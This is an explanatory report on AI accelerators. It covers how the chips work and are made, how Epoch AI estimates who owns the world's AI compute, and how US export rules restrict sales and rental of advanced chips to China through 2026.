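# Who buys AI accelerators: export controls and access to computing power

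## What is an AI accelerator, and how does it get from designer to user?

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models. The best-known families are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend. Data centres link thousands of accelerators to create systems such as ChatGPT and answer users' queries. The industry calls this computing capacity "compute". The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators by the end of 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI, and most leading AI companies still wanted more than they could get. One Taiwanese manufacturer makes nearly all of the most advanced accelerators, and the United States has restricted their sale to China since October 2022. Governments now care as much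 as companies do about who owns accelerators and who can only rent them.

### Arithmetic, memory and links

The central processing unit (CPU) of an ordinary computer handles many kinds of task, largely one step after another. Running an AI model mostly means multiplying its billions of stored numbers, called parameters, by other numbers and adding up the results. Most of these multiplications are independent, so a chip with enough arithmetic circuits can do thousands at once. *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter*, an early primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains that AI chips work in parallel, shorten the path to memory and use less precise numbers, which take fewer transistors to process. CSET estimated that these chips were tens to thousands of times faster and more efficient than CPUs for AI. Over the past decade, precision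 has fallen from 32 bits per number to 8 or even 4, and as a rough rule each halving doubles a chip's speed.

GPUs began as chips for drawing graphics and are still fairly general-purpose. A TPU is an application-specific integrated circuit, a chip customised for a narrow kind of work, in this case the operations of AI models.

An accelerator's fast arithmetic is wasted if its memory can't supply data quickly enough. A large model's parameters do not fit in the small memory on the processor, so most accelerators carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor in the same package. Memory bandwidth, the amount of data the memory can deliver each second, has grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, report that the speed of Nvidia's GPUs on 64-bit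 arithmetic rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold.

How much this gap matters depends on whether the job is training or inference. Training sets a model's parameters. The computer runs the model on enormous amounts of data, measures its errors and adjusts the parameters slightly, over and over for weeks. Inference is running the trained model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, split its compute about evenly in 2025 between inference and research and development, which includes training.

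Ma and Patterson describe two phases of inference in a language model. In "prefill", the chip processes the user's whole prompt at once. This resembles training, and the chip's arithmetic speed usually limits how fast it runs. In "decode", the model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and every token requires another pass through the parameters.

A rough calculation shows that decode for a single user would leave a fast chip's arithmetic circuits idle more than 99% of the time. A model of 80 billion parameters at 8 bits each would just fill the 80 gigabytes of memory on an H100, Nvidia's flagship of 2022. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the H100's bandwidth as 3.35 terabytes a second, so reading every parameter once takes about 24 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token, at two operations per parameter, takes less than a tenth of a millisecond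 at peak speed. Operators reduce the idle time by batching, or processing many users' requests together so that one reading of the parameters serves them all. Memory limits the size of a batch, because each conversation needs its own store of intermediate results, which grows with the length of the text.

The largest models do not fit on one chip, so engineers split them across many chips, which must exchange results at every step. The capacity of the links matters most during training, when the messages are large, while delay does more harm during decode, when they are small and frequent. Ma and Patterson note that before large language models, inference in data centres usually ran on a single chip and only training needed a supercomputer. Now both need systems of many chips, so anyone who wants to run a large model has to obtain the links as well as the accelerators.

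### From the designer to the user

Nvidia designs the H100 at its offices in California. Designing a leading accelerator takes a year or longer, and companies such as Nvidia and AMD employ tens of thousands of people, according to Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made*. Nvidia has no factory for the chip, so it sends the design files to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the foundry for nearly every leading accelerator. The exception is Huawei's Ascend series, which has a separate manufacturing chain because US export controls restricted Huawei's access to TSMC.

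TSMC builds the circuits in layers on a disc of silicon 30 centimetres across. It shines ultraviolet light through a patterned mask, etches away the exposed pattern, and repeats this cycle over hundreds of steps. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines that print the finest features.

SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, and the US company Micron make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). They ship it to TSMC, which mounts the memory stacks beside the processor on a base that carries signals between them. HBM is the most expensive component of an accelerator, and Epoch AI judges that it was perhaps the tightest limit on production in late 2025. Its price per gigabyte rose by 35% between 2023 and 2025, according to Ma and Patterson, while ordinary memory became much cheaper.

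The finished package then goes onto a circuit board, the board into a server and the server into a rack. Specialised assemblers do much of this work, often buying the chips from Nvidia and selling complete machines. The owner of a data centre installs the racks and supplies power and cooling. CoreWeave, a US company whose main business is renting out accelerators, said in May 2025 that it took about three months to go from delivery to paid use; by the end of that year it had cut this to weeks. Customers then rent the machines and run models on them.

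One company can therefore buy an accelerator from its designer, another can own it in service and a third can use it. In the year to January 2026, Nvidia took $42.3 billion, about a fifth of its revenue, from customers with headquarters in Taiwan, according to its *Segment Information*. The company estimates that 76% of the data-centre part of those sales went to end customers in the United States and Europe, so sales by customer headquarters are a poor guide to where the chips are.

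Users are even harder to find in such accounts. In its report for the quarter to April 2026, Nvidia estimated that one "AI research and deployment company" had contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Nvidia did not name the company, though OpenAI describes itself in those words.

A typical route might run from a Taiwanese assembler to CoreWeave to OpenAI, three companies in two countries. Microsoft sometimes rents capacity from a company like CoreWeave and rents it on to its own customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Chinese companies can rent capacity in data centres outside China, so the assembler may be in Taiwan, the machines elsewhere in Asia and the user in Beijing.

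### Two yardsticks

Accelerators differ so much in performance that the number of chips is a poor measure of computing power. Researchers often convert chip counts into H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an H100, then multiplying by the number of chips. The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Google's seventh-generation TPU performs 4,614 trillion, according to Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*, or about 2.3 times as many, so one million of these TPUs equal about 2.3 million H100e.

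US export rules use total processing performance (TPP) to set their thresholds. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H100 can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Multiplying by the number of bits allows chips that work at different precisions to be compared on one scale. Google's newest TPU, for example, does half as many operations a second on 16-bit numbers as on 8-bit ones, so its TPP is about 36,900 either way.

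The table applies both measures to five accelerators, with memory bandwidth from SemiAnalysis and Google Cloud alongside.

| Accelerator | Peak 8-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | H100e | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 1.0 | 15,800 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 1.0 | 15,800 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 2.3 | 36,000 | 8.0 |
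| Google TPU v5p | 459 | 0.23 | 7,300 | 2.8 |
| Google TPU7x | 4,614 | 2.3 | 36,900 | 7.4 |

H100e and TPP usually agree, but they differ for the TPU v5p. This older chip runs no faster with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones, so it counts as less than a quarter of an H100 in H100e but nearly half of one in TPP, when TPP is calculated at 16 bits.

Neither measure includes memory, the links between chips, or software. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, and the two chips score the same on both measures. Yet the H200 could read the 80-billion-parameter model of the earlier example in 17 milliseconds instead of 24, and would produce text about 1.4 times as fast wherever memory speed is the limit. In its own study of what a dollar buys, Epoch AI warns that real performance can differ substantially from the specification sheet because of memory, links and software.

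Leaving out memory and chip-to-chip communication makes a large difference to measured growth. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index that combines both with arithmetic speed. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that, by this index, the world's capacity for agentic inference (models working through long tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. H100e and TPP are a better guide to training than to inference, and they remain in use largely because anyone can calculate them from a data sheet.

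### Buying, designing, renting and paying for access

The most direct way to obtain compute is to buy accelerators. An H100 cost about $26,000 in 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate, not including the server, network, building and power supply. Owners can keep their data on machines they control, and nobody can raise the price of hardware they have already paid for. Installed chips keep working even if a government or supplier stops further deliveries, but they age. For leading chips since Nvidia's V100, the median time from a chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) trained on it was 3.9 years.

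A company with enough demand can design its own accelerators to avoid paying Nvidia's margin. In the quarter to April 2026, Nvidia kept about 75 cents of each dollar of revenue after the direct costs of its products. Google and Amazon pay manufacturing partners whose margins are typically lower. According to Epoch AI's figures, a dollar Google spent on its TPU v6e in late 2025 bought about 2.5 times as much peak performance as a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB300. This overstates Google's advantage because it compares Google's costs with Nvidia's selling price. A company that designs its own chips still depends on TSMC and the makers of HBM, and the savings justify the expense only at very large volumes. Broadcom, Google's main partner for TPUs, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026.

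Most developers rent their hardware, and OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of what they use. Renting lets a developer choose what to run without the cost and delay of building a data centre, but someone else has physical control of the machines. Confidential computing reduces the resulting security risk by keeping data encrypted or isolated while a chip works on it, and Nvidia says that Apple's Private Cloud Compute now uses Nvidia GPUs in this way. The price and continuity of access also depend on the contract and the market. Hourly rental prices for GPUs rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Anthropic was so short of capacity that it agreed to rent a whole data centre of about 300,000 H100e, and part of another, from its direct competitor xAI for up to $15 billion a year.

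The last option is to pay for access to a model that somebody else runs. The customer sends text over the internet and receives an answer, without managing hardware or paying a large sum upfront. This option gives the customer the least control, because the operator handles the data, sets the price and can withdraw the model. The operator is not always the developer. Microsoft, for example, sells access to OpenAI's models on machines that OpenAI does not run. A shortage of accelerators also affects these customers quickly. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that a shortage would raise the price of the most capable models while everyday users move to smaller ones. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model. A user who has them no longer depends on the developer to keep the model available, but still has to buy or rent accelerators to run it.

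## Who owns the world's AI accelerators, and how is that known?

Epoch AI estimates that five US companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. They are Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, known as hyperscalers because of the size of their data centres. Nobody keeps a public register of accelerators, and these companies rarely publish how many they have. Epoch therefore uses chip designers' revenue to estimate how many chips were sold, converts the chips to H100 equivalents, and divides them among owners using company statements, analysts' estimates and press reports.

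### From revenue to chips

Nvidia matters most because its GPUs make up most of the world's AI compute. Each quarter it reports data-centre revenue from compute and from networking equipment separately. Compute brought in $102.3 billion in the year to January 2025. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales starts with compute revenue and subtracts 1–5% for software and cloud services. It then splits the remainder among chip models, mostly using remarks that Nvidia's executives make to investors. For the quarter to April 2025, for example, they said Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200, made up nearly 70% of compute revenue. Dividing each model's revenue by its average price gives an estimate of the number of chips sold.

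The price is uncertain because large customers get discounts and some of Nvidia's revenue comes from complete servers, which cost more per chip than a bare GPU. From reported prices, the researchers estimate a range of $22,000 to $30,000 for the H100 and H200 in 2025.

The model's estimate can be checked against figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwells, excluding China. The model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its total number of chips is only about 2% below Huang's, but it undercounts Blackwells, each of which counts for about 2.3 H100e. Its total in H100e is therefore roughly 7% below Huang's, which is a small error for this kind of estimate.

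Google did not sell TPUs to outside customers before 2026, so the researchers estimate how many it has from the accounts of Broadcom, which sells Google the finished chips. Broadcom's revenue from AI semiconductors was about $20 billion in its 2025 financial year. Roughly 65% of that, or $13 billion, came from custom accelerators, and Google probably paid about $12 billion of it. To convert this spending into a number of chips, the researchers estimate the price of each TPU by adding Broadcom's margin to the likely cost of the processor, memory, packaging and other parts. A TPU v6e costs perhaps $1,600 to $1,900 to make, and Google pays around $4,100 for it. The estimated split between TPU generations in each quarter relies heavily on conversations with experts.

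Estimates of total computing power can change substantially when the assumed split between chip generations changes. In January 2026, Epoch AI revised its estimates of both the production schedule and Broadcom's margins. According to its *Changelog* (2026), the estimated number of TPUs rose by 5% while their combined compute rose by 36%, because the new estimate included a larger share of faster chips.

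The estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 changed even more. The researchers had estimated a total of about 2.5 million chips, based largely on the size of two data centres that Amazon runs for Anthropic. In February 2026 Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million, and the researchers cut their figure to match. A model built on the data-centre evidence alone gives a range of 1.3 to 2.7 million, which only just includes Amazon's number. For Huawei the researchers rely on outside counts, which range from 200,000 to about 800,000 chips for 2025.

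### From chips to owners

Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs are easy to assign to an owner. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership counts every Trainium as Amazon's and every TPU made through the end of 2025 as Google's, even when an outside customer rents the chip.

Nvidia's customers are much harder to separate. Its regulatory filings give the revenue shares of its largest customers without naming them, and most of these are direct buyers such as server assemblers. But Nvidia told investors that large cloud providers accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2025. The researchers take this group to be Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Meta does not run a cloud business, so its purchases are not included in that half. Adding them brings the five companies' share to roughly 60%.

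Analysts then estimate each company's share of the total. The research firm Omdia estimated that in 2024 Microsoft bought 485,000 of Nvidia's AI chips, Meta 224,000, Amazon 196,000, Google 169,000 and Oracle 125,000. Analysts at Bloomberg arrived at similar proportions. Averaging such estimates suggests that Microsoft accounted for about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024 and Meta for about 11%.

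Fewer analysts have published figures for 2025, so the researchers extrapolated and checked the result against capital expenditure, the money a company spends on lasting assets such as buildings and machines. If Meta had kept its 11% share, Nvidia hardware would have been a smaller part of its capital expenditure, even though AI was probably driving that spending up. The researchers found this implausible and raised their estimate of Meta's share to about 13%. The check works less well for Google and Amazon because both spend heavily on their own chips and Amazon also builds warehouses.

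Oracle has had the least coverage of the five. The researchers estimate that it bought 7–8% of Nvidia's AI chips in 2025, which implies just over 500,000 H100e in the first nine months. By September, about 250,000 H100e were running at its largest site, in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI. The two numbers are reasonably consistent, since Oracle also has other customers.

There is better evidence for two smaller owners, xAI and CoreWeave. For xAI, which develops the Grok models and is now part of SpaceX, the researchers count capacity at its two large data centres near Memphis, Tennessee. CoreWeave reported that it had 250,000 GPUs at the end of 2024, and it publishes its power capacity every quarter. During 2024 it added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts, or about 1,470 watts per GPU, including each GPU's share of the server and other equipment. The researchers use this ratio, and higher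 ones for Blackwell chips, to estimate how many chips CoreWeave added in 2025 from the megawatts it added. At typical rental prices, the estimated fleet would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A designer earns $10 billion from hardware in one quarter. Chip A costs $30,000 and brings in 60% of the revenue, while chip B costs $20,000 and brings in 40%, so the designer has sold 200,000 of each. If A is worth 2.5 H100e and B is worth 1, the quarter's sales come to 500,000 + 200,000 = 700,000 H100e. A cloud company that supplied 20% of the revenue would have bought 140,000 H100e.

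This is slightly too low, because the largest customers pay less per chip. If they make up a share *h* of the market and receive a discount *d*, each dollar buys them more chips than the average price would suggest, by a factor of

(1 − *h* × *d*) / (1 − *d*).

With *h* at 50% and *d* at 10%, the factor is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, which raises the cloud company's purchase to about 148,000 H100e.

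Suppose both prices could be 10% higher or lower, and the company's share of revenue could be anything from 18% to 22%. The answer then ranges from about 121,000 H100e, with high prices and a low share, to 181,000, with low prices and a high share. Both extremes are unlikely, because all the errors would have to push the answer in the same direction. A Monte Carlo simulation takes account of this by picking a value for each input at random from its range, calculating the answer, and repeating the process thousands of times. The researchers report the median answer and the values that 5% and 95% of the answers fall below. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the top of most ranges is about twice the bottom.

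The estimated ranges for two owners can overlap even when there is little doubt about which owner has more chips. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that part of the uncertainty is about the total number of Nvidia chips, which affects the estimates for every customer at once. If Nvidia sold more than the model assumes, Microsoft and Meta both have more GPUs and Microsoft is still ahead.

### Who owned what at the end of 2025

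Google had the most compute, at around 5 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts this at roughly a quarter of the world's compute, implying a total of about 20 million H100e. TPUs provided almost 4 million of Google's H100e (range 3.1 to 4.5 million). The other hyperscalers rely mainly on Nvidia, so their shares of Nvidia's data-centre revenue are a fair guide to their relative compute.

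| Owner | Share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, 2024 | Share, 2025 | Main other accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 21% | 21% | AMD GPUs |
| Meta | 11% | 13% | AMD GPUs |
| Amazon | 8% | 9% | 1.4 million Trainium2 (about 0.9 million H100e) |
| Google | 8% | 9% | TPUs (almost 4 million H100e) |
| Oracle | about 5% | 7–8% | AMD GPUs |

The next largest owners after the hyperscalers were CoreWeave, with about 850,000 H100e (including chips it had bought but not yet installed), and xAI, with about 550,000. Mainland Chinese companies together owned about a million H100e, or just over 5% of the total. Each of the four largest US owners had more than that, and the Chinese share had been falling.

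Epoch's data lists the remaining compute, about 17% of the world's total, as "Other", and the researchers do not have a full breakdown of it. Neoclouds, newer companies such as Nebius and Lambda that mainly rent out accelerators, may own most of it. Other owners include research bodies, such as the US national laboratories, and ordinary companies that run AI on their own machines. Tesla told investors that it had the equivalent of 120,000 H100s for training in September 2025, which would be less than 1% of the world's total.

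As the five hyperscalers' share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, their compute grew from 1.7 to 2.4 times that of everyone else combined. In April 2026 Epoch AI had published lower figures, of 60% for early 2024 and about two-thirds for the latest share. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) describes the error behind the difference. Oracle's Nvidia chips had been counted both under Oracle and in "Other", which inflated the world's total by about a million H100e, or 5%. Removing the duplicates raises the latest share from about 68% to 71%.

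### Why the hyperscalers buy so much

Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the three largest cloud businesses and rent accelerators to thousands of customers, including AI developers. Oracle also uses its chips mainly to rent out compute. The four largest hyperscalers also have their own AI laboratories. Those at Google and Meta appear to be well ahead of those at Microsoft and Amazon, and presumably use much more compute.

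Google and Meta also use accelerators to run the AI models that choose which advertisements, videos and posts each user sees. Many of these models now have the same basic design as large language models, and both companies credit AI for recent growth in their advertising revenue. Meta therefore has a reason to own many accelerators even though it has no cloud customers. None of the companies publishes how it divides its chips among these uses, and Epoch's researchers do not rank the uses.

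Google and Amazon can also add capacity by designing their own accelerators. SemiAnalysis estimates that a Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000. The chip has about two-thirds of the H100's peak speed, so matching the speed of one H100 costs Amazon around $6,000, while an H100 sells for more than $20,000. Amazon bought a chip designer, Annapurna Labs, and does much of the work in-house, so its outside partners reportedly earn much less from Trainium than Broadcom earns from Google's TPU. Anthropic is the largest user of Trainium2, which gives Amazon a reliable customer for chips that few others have tried.

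Google and Amazon have their own chips but still use Nvidia's. Nvidia's GPUs remain the most popular choice among cloud customers, and a cloud provider without them would lose business. Google also can't get enough TPUs to fill its data centres, according to an industry analyst quoted by Epoch AI. By August 2024, Google had ordered 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200s, worth about $15 billion. Microsoft and Meta have chip programmes too, and Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own accelerators. But the ownership data leaves out both programmes, which are small compared with Google's and Amazon's.

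Nvidia therefore depends on a few very large customers, at least two of which make serious alternatives to its products. It has invested in neoclouds partly to prevent these customers from dominating the market. Its sales seem to be becoming less concentrated. Nvidia said that its top five cloud and hyperscale customers accounted for slightly over 50% of data-centre revenue in the quarter to January 2026, down from the figure of about 60% that its earlier statements imply. Revenue from those five still rose, but other customers bought more of the additional chips.

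### Purchases in 2026

Ownership shares can change quickly. The amount of compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that rate holds through December, chips sold in 2026 will provide about 60% of all the compute sold by then, and the chips counted in the 71% figure will provide less than half.

TPU shipments have grown even faster. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second quarter and about half of the TPU compute Google owned at the end of 2025. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* (2026) reports that Broadcom's AI semiconductor revenue rose 221% in a year to $16.7 billion in its third financial quarter, and that the company expected $21.7 billion in the next.

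Some of these TPUs no longer belong to Google. Anthropic placed orders worth $21 billion with Broadcom in late 2025 and early 2026, and Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, spoke of one gigawatt of TPU compute for Anthropic in 2026. Epoch AI calculates that a gigawatt would power about 600,000 of the newest TPUs, or 10–20% of the year's production. Those TPUs would provide about 1.4 million H100e, as much as CoreWeave and xAI owned together at the end of 2025. Counting every TPU as Google's worked well before these orders, but it would now overstate Google's share.

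OpenAI and Meta are also ordering custom chips. In MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, Broadcom CEO Hock Tan describes a contract to deploy 1.3 gigawatts of chips for OpenAI in 2027 and an agreement with Meta for 3 gigawatts of Meta's custom chips by the end of 2028. Broadcom began shipping OpenAI's first chip the following quarter.

Outside investors are paying for much of this computing power. Broadcom has arranged with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to support more than 20 gigawatts of compute for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. The first $35 billion in financing, for Anthropic's gigawatt of compute, closed in June. The investors may end up with a legal claim on machines that only Anthropic uses, so it is not obvious who should count as the owner.

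Spending on AI is large enough to appear in national statistics. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) reports that businesses' spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings reached 2.5% of the value of US output in the third quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 1.3% from 2009 to 2024. Klein also sees the AI labs becoming hyperscalers themselves. So far they have mostly signed contracts, and orders for 2027 or 2028 don't add to the current stock. *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (Air Street Press, 2026) therefore lists each owner's Nvidia GPUs as deployed, installing or announced.

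### What the ownership figures leave out

Chips that a designer has sold may not be running yet. Nvidia records revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a server assembler, and the finished machine must still be shipped to its owner and installed. The data may therefore count chips as a hyperscaler's while they are still in a factory in Taiwan. It also leaves out Nvidia's own stock of unsold and undelivered hardware, worth $21 billion at the end of 2025. It does not subtract chips that owners have retired, but this matters little for now because most of the world's compute is less than two years old.

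Ownership is defined loosely here. xAI shares ownership of its second Memphis data centre with outside investors, but the researchers assign the whole site to xAI because they aim to identify who controls the hardware. Epoch AI advises against using the figures to value a company's assets. Owners also rent from one another. Meta, for example, has signed deals to use capacity at Google and CoreWeave, so it can use more compute than it owns.

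The data does not record which country the machines are in. US hyperscalers often build data centres abroad, and Oracle serves Chinese customers from sites outside China. Nvidia's sales by customer headquarters do not show location either. In October 2026 Epoch AI released a separate database that uses customs records and domestic production figures. It shows that 72% of the compute sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips made there. The US figure is close to the hyperscalers' 71% only by coincidence, because some of the hyperscalers' chips are abroad and many chips in the United States belong to smaller companies.

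The 5% share for Chinese companies covers only chips bought through official channels. Epoch AI estimates separately that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e of Nvidia chips into mainland China in 2024 and 2025. Counting them would raise the Chinese share to between 7% and 13%. Most of the increase would come from the "Other" category, since the smuggled chips appear to have passed through server assemblers and smaller cloud companies in Asia.

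## What do the US export rules restrict?

US export rules restrict Chinese companies' use of AI accelerators without banning it entirely. They require a licence to send the fastest chips to China, to more than 40 other countries, or to a company headquartered in China that operates anywhere in the world. Since 19 November 2026, they have also covered much of the rental of computing power, by requiring a licence to supply chips for an overseas data centre that gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 760 H100s.

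The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, issues the rules, decides on licences and investigates violations. It normally refuses to license the fastest chips for China, but since January 2026 it has considered applications for the H200 case by case.

### How a US rule binds a chip made in Taiwan

An H100 can travel from TSMC's factory in Taiwan to a server assembler and on to a data centre in Malaysia without ever entering the United States. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) claims authority over it through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export law to a foreign-made product if the product, or essential equipment in the factory that made it, results directly from certain US technology or software. Accelerators easily meet this test. Engineers design them with software from US companies such as Synopsys and Cadence, and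 TSMC's production lines depend on machines from the US companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA.

The Malaysian owner therefore needs US permission to send the chips on to China (a "re-export" in export law), even if no American takes part in the deal. Passing the chips to someone else in Malaysia, or using them differently there, can count as an "in-country transfer", which may also need a licence.

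BIS has no police powers in Malaysia or Taiwan, but it can put a foreign company on its Entity List, which cuts the company off from US goods and technology. TSMC could not keep its factories running for long without its US suppliers, so it has a strong reason to comply.

A sale may need a licence because of the item, the destination, the end user or the end use. Item controls cover products that meet a technical description, such as a minimum speed. Most leading accelerators fall under entry 3A090 on BIS's control list. Destination controls apply to countries, which BIS sorts into groups. Country Group D:5 contains the more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea.

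End-user controls depend on who the buyer is. BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, and since 2023 exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, including its subsidiaries abroad. End-use controls restrict what the product will be used for. Since 2022, exporters have needed a licence for parts that they know will go into a Chinese supercomputer, even if those parts are too ordinary to be on the list of controlled products.

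In 2024, selling 5,000 H100s to a Chinese company for a data centre in Jakarta would have required a licence because of where the company was headquartered, even though Indonesia was not a restricted destination. An Indonesian company could normally have bought the same chips without a licence and rented them to the same Chinese company. The November 2026 rule was written to close this gap.

### The technical tests of 2022 and 2023

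BIS first restricted accelerators by their technical properties on 7 October 2022. BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) recounts that the controls covered advanced chips, computers containing them, and chipmaking equipment. Exporting a chip to China required a licence if its total processing performance (TPP) was at least 4,800 and its links could carry at least 600 gigabytes a second to and from other chips. Nvidia's 2020 flagship, the A100, was just above the first threshold and exactly at the second.

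Nvidia could therefore slow the links between chips without reducing the chips' computing speed. It sold Chinese customers the A800 and H800, whose links ran at 400 gigabytes a second. An H800 calculated as fast as an H100 on AI work. The slower links hampered training, but good engineers could partly work around this.

In October 2023, BIS dropped link speed from the test and required a licence for any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. To stop designers from splitting one large chip into several small ones, BIS introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 fell into the most restricted class if its density was at least 5.92. A second, less restricted class covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of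 at least 3.2.

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under these limits. Its TPP is 2,368 and its density is about 2.9, so it fell just outside both parts of the second class.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | Licence for China, October 2022 test | Licence for China, October 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
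| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's arithmetic speed, but its memory delivers 4 terabytes a second, compared with the H100's 3.35. The H20 can therefore be faster at inference when memory bandwidth limits the speed. The 2023 export test measured a chip's usefulness for training much better than its usefulness for inference.

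The 2023 rules also extended the licence requirement to more countries, including the Gulf states and Vietnam, and to Chinese-headquartered companies abroad. BIS's *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules* describes the rules as reinforcing the 2022 controls.

In December 2024, BIS extended its controls further up the supply chain. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) applied the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment and restricted high-bandwidth memory, which both Chinese and Nvidia accelerators need.

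BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), issued in January, requires foundries to presume that any advanced logic chip they make is a restricted accelerator. A foundry can set the presumption aside if BIS has approved the chip's designer, or if a trusted packaging company confirms that the chip has too few transistors to be a restricted accelerator. BIS meant the rule to stop front companies from ordering chips on behalf of Huawei and other restricted designers.

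### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere. BIS published it on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office.

The rule divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could keep buying with few limits, while China and the other embargoed countries remained barred from buying. Most other countries, including India, Switzerland and Singapore, would each have received a quota of about 790 million TPP through 2027, equal to 50,000 H100s. Data-centre operators that passed a security review could have exceeded the quota.

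Under an exception for smaller buyers, a company could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year (about 1,700 H100s) without a licence, and these imports didn't count against its country's quota. The company first had to sign a certification. The exporter also had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more (about 200 H100s), according to a law firm's summary on JD Supra. The rule also created the first export control on model weights, the trained parameters of a model. This control applied to the most advanced models whose developers keep the weights private.

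BIS gave exporters 120 days to comply with most of the rule. In May 2025, days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Chip companies and several partner governments had protested, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Some of its provisions had restated older guidance, so companies could not be sure which parts still applied.

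### The H20, the H200 and the government's share

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The letter also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two. The published test had left out both properties. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mainly for H20 stock and orders it could no longer use.

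The government reversed course within three months. Nvidia said in July that officials had promised to grant the licences, and in August the administration confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from the licensed chips. Nvidia told investors that no published regulation set out this arrangement. Lawyers doubted that it was legal, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control law of 2018 forbids charging a fee for a licence application.

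On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. The following month, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) implemented the announcement by allowing case-by-case review of applications for China if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6.5 terabytes a second. The H200 is below both limits, at 15,800 and 4.8, while the B200 exceeds both, at 36,000 and 8.0.

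An exporter applying to sell to China must also certify that the sale will not delay deliveries to US customers. For each product, it may ship to China at most half as much computing power as it ships to buyers in the United States. The Chinese buyer must have procedures to prevent prohibited users from accessing the machines. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they leave for China.

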